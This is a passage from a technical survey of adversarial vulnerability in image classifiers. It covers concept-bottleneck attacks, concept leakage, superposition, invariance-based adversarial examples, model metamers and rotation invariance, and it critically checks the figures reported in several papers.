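Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, starts from the concept vector instead of the image. For a linear readout with weight vector $w_i$ for class $i$, the shortest concept change that brings class $t$ level with the current class $y$ has length

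$$\frac{s_y - s_t}{\|w_t - w_y\|},$$

where $s_y$ and $s_t$ are the two classes' scores. Sridhar trained a bottleneck model on 15 bird species with 312 attributes and reports a typical shortest change of 0.46. A defence called SPECTRA adds a training term that rewards longer ones.

| Strength of the stability term | Accuracy | Reported concept change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
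| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

Sridhar claims in the abstract an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy preserved to within 2.2%, but the increase and the accuracy figure come from different models. The model that reaches 4,249.58 has an accuracy more than ten percentage points below the starting value.

The larger figure also cannot be the distance at which the class changes. Each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so two concept vectors are at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. A model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species must output several classes, so every concept vector has another within 17.7 that receives a different class. The figure of 14.30 is doubtful too, because it is about four fifths of the largest possible distance.

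Sridhar further claims that making attacks harder in concept space makes them harder in input space. The argument uses the encoder's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch an input change. For a linear encoder, this is the largest singular value. Producing a concept change $\delta_c$ therefore requires an input change of length at least

$$\|\delta_x\| \ge \frac{\|\delta_c\|}{L}.$$

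This bound is correct, but its value depends on $L$, which Sridhar never measures. If $L$ were 10, a required concept change of 14.3 would guarantee only that the input change has length at least 1.43. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, that is less than one brightness level per number. With $L = 1{,}000$, the guarantee would be a hundred times weaker still. (The true cost of an attack may be well above the bound, but the bound cannot establish that.)

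A larger concept change does not always require a larger input change. This contradicts a second, stronger theorem, under which the required input change grows by at least the difference in concept lengths divided by $L$. For the encoder $g(x) = (10x_1, x_2)$, which has $L = 10$, the concept change $(0.8, 0)$ needs an input change of only 0.08, while the smaller concept change $(0, 0.4)$ needs 0.4. If a defence blocks only the smaller concept change, an attacker can still make the larger one with a fifth of the input change that the blocked one needed.

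The training term also applies to the wrong part of the model. It uses the annotated concepts and the readout's weights, so it sends no gradient to the encoder, which turns pixels into concepts. Sridhar shows two attacked bird photographs for which the defended model's prediction did not change, but does not report accuracy under input attacks across a test set. A convincing test would run such attacks on the complete model and, ideally, estimate $L$ near the test images.

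### Information that leaks through the bottleneck

Even without an attacker, a score named "horns" may carry information about other things. Suppose it equals $h + 0.05b$, where $h$ is 1 if the animal has horns and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if it stands on grass and 0 otherwise. The possible scores are 0, 0.05, 1 and 1.05, so a flexible readout can recover both facts from the score. The output can then depend on the background, although grass is not a named concept.

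Researchers on concept bottleneck models call this concept leakage, and it is also leakage in the wider sense used so far.

The training objective encourages this whenever the named concepts are not enough to predict the label. If grass helps to identify cows, the encoder can reduce the label loss a lot by making the horn score depend slightly on grass, which raises the concept loss only a little. Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that training the encoder and readout together caused significant leakage, even when they explicitly decorrelated the concepts.

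Sinha and Zhang describe other signs that concept scores measure more than the concepts they are named after. In one experiment, researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and models still output particular values for that concept. Other researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a score, and found that the scores also depended on background noise.

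One remedy adds unnamed concepts to the bottleneck to carry the extra information, so that the named concepts no longer need to encode it. Another gives the readout direct access to the image through a side channel. Both can reduce the extra information in the named scores, but neither makes the whole classifier invariant to it, because it still reaches the output through the unnamed concepts or the side channel.

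### Predictive features that are easy to change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an influential explanation of why training produces fragile encoders, those with a large $L$. It argues that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but can be destroyed or reversed by a small perturbation. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these features.

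Their best-known experiment trains a network on images with the wrong labels. They start with a photograph of, say, a dog, perturb it slightly until a trained classifier outputs "cat", and label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They make a whole training set this way and train a network on it. Surprisingly, the network behaves correctly on clean images, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025).

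The result suggests that the perturbation contains patterns that also appear in real cat photographs. These patterns are useful for prediction, though people don't notice them. If the perturbation were meaningless noise that exploited a flaw in the first classifier, a network trained on it should learn nothing about real cats.

The experiment concerns patterns in the input, so it doesn't show how a network stores those patterns or whether the way it stores them adds to the fragility.

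### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more features than a representation has dimensions. In the usual linear description, the representation is a sum

$$z = \sum_{i} a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, here taken to have length 1. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

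$$\langle v_j, z\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \langle v_j, v_i\rangle.$$

The second term is the interference from the other features. It is usually small on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features whose overlaps with the target have the same sign. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.2, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 1.

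Three features in a plane are enough to produce an adversarial example. Let

$$v_1 = (1,0), \qquad v_2 = (0,1), \qquad v_3 = (0.707, 0.707),$$

and let the correct label be the number of the strongest feature. The readout picks the class with the largest $\langle v_j, z\rangle$. When only one feature is active, it is always right. For $a = (1,0,0)$, for instance, the three scores are 1, 0 and 0.707.

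Now raise the second feature to 0.42. The representation becomes $(1, 0.42)$, and the scores are

$$1, \qquad 0.42, \qquad 0.707 \times 1.42 \approx 1.004.$$

The classifier outputs class 3, although feature 3 is absent and feature 1 is still the strongest. Features 1 and 2 each overlap feature 3, so together they produce a signal that resembles it.

The attacker can do a little better by changing all three features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best direction for a linear network. If $W$ is the encoder's matrix and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the readout weights of the target and original classes, the $\ell_2$ attack that most increases the target's lead is

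$$\delta \propto W^\top(w_k - w_j).$$

In the example, this direction is $(-0.29, 0.71, 0.29)$, and a step of length 0.36 changes the output. Changing the correct label would take a step of length 0.71, so an attack with a budget between these two lengths can change the output without changing the correct label.

Overlap does not always have this effect. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, every overlap is $-0.5$ and the score for class $j$ is

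$$1.5a_j - 0.5(a_1 + a_2 + a_3).$$

The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the class with the strongest feature always gets the highest score and no perturbation can cause an error. The same arrangement fails if the task is to detect each feature separately, because three equally strong features add up to the zero vector. Whether superposition is harmful therefore depends on how the directions are arranged, the task, and how many features share the space.

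### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer. Vulnerability to adversarial perturbations rose with the number of stored features, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

In the reverse test, adversarial training made the small networks store fewer features. Among the models compared, average interference was about twice as high without it. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

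The true features of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a small number of active features. With that number fixed, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, as one would expect if those models contain less superposition. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack barely changed it.

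The ResNet18 evidence is weaker than the evidence from small networks because Gorton and Lewis could not directly reduce superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness improved. Adversarial training changes many things at once, so it may make activations easier to reconstruct for some reason other than reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their results are compatible with several causes of adversarial examples.

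Stevinson and colleagues test the mechanism on a task where the correct label is known after any perturbation. Each input coordinate carries evidence for one class, and the label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input and then computes a score for each class. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. This is unsurprising for a linear network, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

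When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, and so no compression, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the output also changed the correct label. When the number of dimensions was fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

The arrangement of features also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another with a different random start. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised this to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all the classes forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

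Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the readout of a vision transformer trained to classify images. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed the image towards each class other than the original and the target. They compared this profile with one predicted from the overlaps between the readout's weight vectors. On ten classes of small photographs, the correlation between the two profiles was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

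That correlation shows that interference shapes attacks when features share few dimensions, but not how much of the vulnerability interference causes. With two dimensions, the classifier was also only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

They also found the effect without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay shrinks leftover weights on directions absent from the training data, as in the networks of Melamed and colleagues, but too much may crowd the remaining features.

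### Whether the two explanations are compatible

Either non-robust features or superposition alone can produce adversarial examples. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, every coordinate contributes to the correct label in the same way, so the data contain no misleadingly predictive patterns. The errors appear only when the network has to compress the coordinates.

Conversely, a classifier can be fragile even when its coordinates don't overlap. The classifier in the last section, which output the sign of $z_1 + 100z_2$, kept $z_1$ and $z_2$ separate, but a tiny change to $z_2$ made it wrong. If $z_2$ also predicts the label in the training data, it is a non-robust feature.

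Both mechanisms can operate together in a large network. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that they are linked because adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

Elimadi tested this in small networks of the kind that Gorton and Lewis used, with 30 strong features of amplitude 6 and 70 weak features of amplitude 0.2, which stand for the non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none, so the network had room for all 100 features and the attacks must have caused it to drop the weak ones.

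The clean result depends heavily on the experiment's setup. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length. At the highest sparsity, this is nearly 1, almost five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The weak features also contribute only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as the strong ones, so dropping them increases the error very little. In photographs, non-robust features can improve accuracy, so a network may be more likely to keep them.

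Elimadi's chain of causes also allows another reading of the ResNet18 results, in which adversarial training improves robustness by removing fragile features and lower superposition is a side effect. But in an earlier experiment by Elimadi, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored even though all 100 had the same amplitude. So crowding alone may cause a network to drop features.

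The relabelled-data experiment does not settle the matter either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations activate combinations of useful features, which a new network could learn from. The three-direction example gives this some support. An attack from class 1 to class 3 raises feature 2 the most, and an attack from class 2 to class 3 raises feature 1 the most, but on average feature 3 rises by 0.36 per unit of attack length and the other two by 0.25 each. A network trained on both kinds of attack could therefore learn the right association. Gorton and Lewis offer this only as a theoretical explanation. Testing it would require repeating the relabelling experiment in networks with known features and different amounts of superposition.

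## Classifiers that ignore too much

The attacks in the last section change a classifier's output without changing the correct label. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring something the label depends on, so that its output stays the same when the label changes. Inputs that exploit this failure are called invariance-based adversarial examples. They are easy to construct when we know what the classifier ignores, as with the two-spheres classifier that never uses the last coordinate, but this is hard to find out for a trained image classifier.

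### An invertible network

Jacobsen and colleagues approached this problem by building a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. Their network $F$ maps an image of $d$ numbers to a vector of $d$ numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. The vector has two parts,

$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n).$$

The first part, $z_s$, contains one logit per class. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit and never uses the second part, $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues call $z_n$ the "nuisance variables", but "unused variables" is a safer name because their experiments test whether the label depends on $z_n$.

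An ordinary network loses information gradually over many layers, so it is hard to tell what is missing at the end. In the invertible network, everything missing from the logits is in $z_n$. The invertible network was somewhat less accurate than the better standard networks of the time. Its top-1 error on the ImageNet validation set was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

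To see what the logits leave out, Jacobsen and colleagues take the logits $z_s$ of one image and the unused variables $\tilde z_n$ of another, and run the network backwards on the combination:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

They call this metameric sampling. The new image has exactly the same logits as the first one, so the classifier gives both images the same probability for every class.

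Suppose a network recognised cows only by the grass. Combining the logits from an image of a cow on grass with the unused variables from an image of a penguin on snow would then produce an image of something like a penguin on grass, and the network would still output "cow". If the logits contained everything that distinguishes cows from penguins, the new image would show a cow, perhaps with the lighting of the penguin image.

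### What metameric sampling found

The network correctly classified every test point on the two spheres, which had radii 1 and 10. But metameric sampling showed that any inner point could move to the outer sphere along certain directions without changing the predicted class. A second classifier, trained only on the variables the first did not use, also classified all ordinary points correctly and did not fail along those directions.

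On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the new images looked like the images that had supplied the unused variables, so almost any picture could be combined with any set of logits. Jacobsen and colleagues did not ask people to label the new images, but they did train a classifier on the unused variables alone to measure how much information about the digits these contain. It misclassified 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% for the logits.

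The combinations can be unnatural. They would follow the distribution of real images only if $z_s$ and $z_n$ were independent, and some of the ImageNet images have coloured artifacts. But the invertible design does not cause the failure, which also occurs in a standard ResNet-152, a network with no inverse. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust one image until its ResNet-152 logits approximately matched those of another. The adjusted image could still show one class while its logits corresponded to a different one.

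### Why cross-entropy permits this

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Minimising it maximises a lower bound on $I(y; z_s)$, the information that the logits contain about the label. Once the logits predict the label well, the loss does not train the network to use further evidence.

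Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with digits that have one extra pixel, whose position gives away the class. If the ten digits are equally common, the label contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of information, and the pixel alone supplies all of it. Since the network $F$ loses nothing, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

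Suppose $z_s$ encodes only the pixel and $z_n$ encodes the shape of the digit. Then $I(y;z_s)$ and $I(y;z_n)$ are both 3.32 bits, and both conditional terms are zero. The cross-entropy can't improve, even though the logits don't encode the shape. If the pixel disappears at test time, the logits lose all their information about the label.

Trained networks behaved much like this. Without the extra pixel, a ResNet misclassified 73.8% of the test digits and the invertible network 57.1%, although neither had made any errors in training. In a second data set, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one at test time. The error rates rose to 87.8% for the ResNet and 73.7% for the invertible network, compared with 90% for random guessing.

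### Independence cross-entropy

The proposed remedy adds a second classifier $q_\phi$, which tries to predict the label from the unused variables, and trains the network to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\right].$$

Jacobsen and colleagues call this the independence cross-entropy loss. In the pixel example, the network has to remove the digit's shape from $z_n$. Because $F$ is invertible, that information can only go into the logits. In practice, they add another term that encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent.

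Their theorem about the loss makes three assumptions:

- Training removes all information about the label from the unused variables, so $I(y;z_n) = 0$.
- The shift from training to test data does not put any such information back.
- After the shift, knowing $z_n$ does not make $z_s$ more informative about the label.

The last assumption excludes cases where, for example, the label is whether two bits are equal, with one bit in $z_s$ and the other in $z_n$. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

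Under these assumptions, the chain rule gives $I(y;x) \le I(y;z_s)$ on the shifted data. The logits can't contain more information about the label than the input does, so the two quantities are equal. The printed theorem instead equates the information in the logits with that in the *training* inputs, which also requires assuming that the shift leaves $I(y;x)$ unchanged. This assumption holds for the digits, whose shapes determine the label with or without the pixel.

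Even a perfect result of this kind doesn't guarantee the right output. For instance, if a shift swapped the 3 and 8 logits, they would contain as much information as before, but the classifier would get every 3 and 8 wrong.

With the new loss, the error of a classifier that predicted digits from the unused variables rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed at about 0.38%. Metameric sampling now changed a digit's style but usually not its identity. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information from the unused variables. But the classifier was right 72% of the time, when guessing would give 10%, so those variables still contain plenty of label information and the theorem's first assumption doesn't hold for this network.

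The loss also helped on the shifted digits. It reduced the error by 22 percentage points without the extra pixel, from 57.1% to 34.7%, and by 14 points with random textures, from 73.7% to 60.0%. Jacobsen and colleagues report larger improvements, of about 38 and 28 points, but these compare their network with the ResNet and so include the effect of the architecture as well as the loss. All the tests of the new loss used digits.

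### Distances that disagree with the oracle

Metameric sampling doesn't limit how much an image may change. This makes attacks on the final decision trivial, because an attacker who wants an image wrongly classified as a cow can pick any photograph that the classifier already mistakes for one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the changed image to be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. They also require that people assign the changed image a different class from the original, so an unrecognisable image doesn't count.

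They then ask whether adversarial training within a norm budget can prevent both kinds of failure. The answer depends on how well the norm is aligned with the oracle. A distance is aligned if, from any input $x$, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different label. The earlier goldfinch photograph shows that the $\ell_2$ norm is misaligned, because the pineapple and the harmless noise were equally large changes in that norm.

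Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that changes its correct label. Suppose the correct label is the sign of $z$, and the input also has a nuisance coordinate $t$. At $z = 1$ and $t = 0$, the label changes once $z$ falls by just over 1, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 1. Shifting $t$ by 5 doesn't change the label.

Training with a budget of 1 or less doesn't cover that shift, so the classifier may end up sensitive to it. Training with a budget of 5 covers the shift, but it also requires the same output at $z = -1$, where the correct label is different. No single budget rules out the sensitivity without also requiring the wrong invariance.

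The same argument applies to any input at which the distance and the oracle are misaligned. A budget that is too large forces invariance errors on every classifier that satisfies it, while one that is too small only allows sensitivity errors, which training might still avoid. The classifier that outputs the sign of $z$ makes neither kind of error, so the problem is the training objective.

A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a fully aligned one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input by its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

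### Digits that people relabel

To test whether this matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image data set on which models were robust to fairly large perturbations. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background.

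Their automated attack takes a test digit and searches for the closest image of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moves the original towards that image as far as the budget permits. A variant changes only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand at each $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Forty people labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for the digit. No unchanged digit met this threshold, but the few-pixel attack succeeded on 55% of the digits. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% and the hand-made changes on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%, so the automated search missed many changes that a person could find.

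The attack doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test every model. The table compares three models on two measures. The first is accuracy under ordinary attacks, which try to change the model's output, and it counts the original label as correct. The second is accuracy on the relabelled digits from the automated attack, and it counts only the new human label as correct.

| Model | Ordinary attack, 0.3 | Relabelled digits, 0.3 | Ordinary attack, 0.4 | Relabelled digits, 0.4 |
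|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The undefended model did worst by the usual measure, but it did better on the relabelled digits than all five defended models that Tramèr and colleagues tested. This held at both budgets, although the smaller one had only about 21 relabelled digits, so small differences between models there mean little.

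A classifier with a valid robustness guarantee can still mislabel images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proof that at least 87% of its outputs on the MNIST test set stay correct under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct even if people would label the changed image differently. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the model's output matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

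These figures are almost exactly what a model would score if it never changed its answer. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, leaving the original label unchanged for 63% and 12%.

The earlier digit classifier is a simple example of this mechanism. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, which also deletes any stroke fainter than 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people can become the same image after rounding.

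Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the models agreed with people on the relabelled digits. Surprisingly, the excess invariance extended to larger perturbations than the robustness did. A model trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an undefended model to relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

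### Overly robust features

These models classified 99% of clean digits correctly even though they ignore real changes of class. This is partly because MNIST doesn't contain images close to the boundary between two classes. Its digits are centred and almost purely black and white, so two digits of different classes usually differ by nearly 1 in at least one pixel. A model can therefore keep its output constant within 0.4 of every training image without contradicting any label.

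That explains how such a model can fit its training data, but to classify new digits it also needs features that predict the label in the data set and survive large perturbations, even though people don't use them to decide the label. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST and hard to change within a perturbation budget of 0.4. It is probably a weak predictor of the class for digits in general. Overly robust features are the counterpart of the non-robust features in the last section, which small perturbations can destroy.

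In a simplified version of their mathematical example, the label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is always $0.5$ or $-0.5$. A second feature $x_2$ is always $1$ or $-1$. Its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the world at large, but 99% of the time in the cleaned-up data set, which leaves out unusual inputs.

Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.99 produces a classifier that relies on $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, the feature that defines the label. An attacker can reverse the sign of $x_1$ with a change of just over 0.5, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ fails on every input under attack. No change within the budget can reverse the sign of $x_2$, so a classifier that uses $x_2$ is 99% accurate under attack. With a budget below 0.5, a classifier based on $x_1$ would be correct on every input, even under attack.

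Someone who knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant can randomise it in the training data, so that only $x_1$ predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting the digits before each perturbation. Models trained this way matched human labels more often on the relabelled digits. High robustness at large budgets also became harder to reach, as expected if such robustness requires misclassifying some digits. The models trained at large budgets still matched human labels less often than an undefended model did.

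### Evidence beyond handwritten digits

For larger images, Tramèr and colleagues show that the conditions for the failure exist, but they don't measure the failure itself. Besides the goldfinch, they turned a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of $\ell_2$ norm 22. They also cite earlier work in which an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. In CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 could fool people, and some researchers were already trying to train models to be robust to changes of 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues expected the tradeoff to appear in such tasks once models became robust to larger changes.

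Later work on CIFAR-10 takes the problem into account during training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) note that at large budgets, some perturbations change the label people would give an image and others do not. Simply extending the usual methods to such budgets therefore works badly. Their method tries to match the network's predictions on perturbed images to the oracle's, and they report better accuracy than earlier defences at both 8/255 and 16/255. However, accuracy under an ordinary attack can't confirm this match, because it counts the original label as correct even where people would choose another.

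Another approach is to train on invariance-based adversarial examples. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a convolutional network became fairly robust to both kinds of adversarial example when trained on them at the same time, but not when trained on one kind after the other. It also reports that an earlier algorithm for generating the examples assigned wrong labels, and it uses human labels in their place. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only when people agreed on it, so their relabelling rates don't have this problem.

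Designers can also build a wrong invariance into a network. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) tests a network that ignores all shifts along one axis, using an artificial data set of rolled-up surfaces in which such shifts sometimes change the label. When most of the shifts changed the label, the network's accuracy was below about 70%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, could reach 25 percentage points, so a user could not rely on low confidence as a warning of errors.

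### Model metamers

None of these tests shows where in a network the excess invariance arises. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this stage by stage in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen stage nearly matched those of a natural image. The result is a model metamer, an input that the network treats as nearly the same as the original from that stage on. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should see the same kind of object in both.

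People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, but for all ten standard image networks, recognition declined at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for four image networks trained without labels, and for two speech networks, where people tried to identify words.

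A metamer that looks like noise isn't an adversarial example under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people would not assign it to another class. It still shows that the network ignores the difference between an object and no object.

Much of this invariance seems to be specific to each network. Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that other networks could recognise were also easier for people to recognise. If every network ignored the same things, they would have recognised one another's metamers even when people could not. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs and proposes changes to their architecture and training to reduce the excess invariance it finds.

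Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. But more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified networks that were about equally robust, and one had far more recognisable metamers than the other.

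Adversarial robustness requires a network to give the same class to inputs that look the same to people. For the network's metamers to be recognisable, people must give the same class to inputs that the network represents identically. A classifier that labels everything "cow" meets the first requirement but fails the second. Meeting the second alone is little evidence that a network can recognise anything, because a network that just copies its input also meets it.

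### Representations of robustly trained models

Adversarial training had shown a similar benefit in an earlier study. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, start from a source image $x_1$ and search for a change that gives it the representation of a target image $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \|g(x_1+\delta) - g(x_2)\|_2.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector in the network's last layer before the logits. For a standard ResNet-50, a small change to the source made its representation nearly identical to the target's, though the result still looked like the source.

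For a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 3, the search produced an image that looked like the target. Matching the target's representation took a change far larger than 3, so the training had an effect well beyond that limit. The search also worked for targets from classes the network had never seen. On nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, this network was 92.4% accurate on clean images and 81.9% accurate under attack, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for the standard network.

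*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found a similar difference in the logits. It used a generator to turn logits and random noise into an image. When the noise changed but the logits stayed fixed, the image's meaning changed less for a robust ResNet-152 than for a standard one.

### The size of the budget

Adversarial training thus seems to reduce excess invariance in photographs and increase it in digits. Tramèr and colleagues call the results of Engstrom and colleagues "orthogonal" to theirs, because their own work examines final decisions under bounded changes, not internal representations. The size of the perturbation budget relative to $\varepsilon^*$, the distance to the nearest change of class, could also help explain the difference, though neither paper makes this inference.

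If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, the network is trained to ignore only changes that preserve the label. This can remove invariance errors as well as sensitivity errors because, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the same input can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting point.

For the earlier score with 10,000 leaky nuisance coordinates, the invariance-based adversarial example at $z = -1$ and every $t_i = 0.02$ is also a sensitivity error relative to the starting point $z = -1$ and every $t_i = 0$, because moving between the two points changes the output but not the label. Removing the leakage corrects both errors. The images that Engstrom and colleagues made for the standard network fit this pattern, since each looks like the source but has the representation of the target.

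If the budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, training also pushes the network to ignore real changes of class, as happened with the budget of 5 in the two-coordinate example.

The available numbers are consistent with this account. Engstrom and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, while replacing the object in two photographs took changes with norms of 19 and 22. For digits, the budget of 0.4 was large enough to change the class of 88% of the hand-edited examples. But two photographs are weak evidence of how small a class-changing edit can usually be, and Tramèr and colleagues expect smaller changes to be enough when the object is small.

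Budget size may not be the whole explanation. Digit classifiers trained with budgets below 0.1 were already more vulnerable to the relabelled digits than undefended ones, and changes that small are unlikely to turn one digit into another. A direct test would apply both methods to the same models, for example by asking people to identify metamers from digit classifiers trained at budgets from 0.1 to 0.4.

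## Invariance to known transformations

Designers know some nuisances in advance. For example, a simple formula can rotate any image by 10 degrees or shift it by three pixels. A designer can therefore produce transformed copies of an image and require the same output for all of them.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A set of transformations is a group if applying two of them in succession always gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set. The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group $G$. The orbit of an image $x$ is the set of all its transformed copies $Tx$, here four images. A classifier $h$ is invariant under $G$ if

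$$h(Tx) = h(x) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ in } G \text{ and every } x.$$

An encoder $g$ is equivariant if transforming the input changes the representation in a predictable way,

$$g(Tx) = \rho(T)\,g(x),$$

where $\rho(T)$ is a fixed operation on representations, such as reordering the coordinates. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho(T)$ does nothing. An equivariant representation still contains the orientation of the image, so a later step has to remove it.

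Many familiar nuisances don't form groups. Blurring usually has no inverse, and neither does a shift that pushes pixels off the edge of the picture. Rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group because two of them can add up to 60. The set of all additive noise patterns does form a group, since subtracting a pattern undoes it, but these patterns can turn any image into any other, so only a constant classifier is invariant to all of them.

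For these nuisances, the realistic goal is a constant output over a limited set of transformed copies. The task may also require this limit. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a digit classifier that is invariant to every rotation cannot distinguish the two.

### Averaging over four rotations

Any score $s$ becomes exactly invariant under a finite group if we average it over the orbit,

$$\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} s(Tx).$$

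Starting from a rotated copy of $x$ produces the same copies in a different order, so the average is the same.

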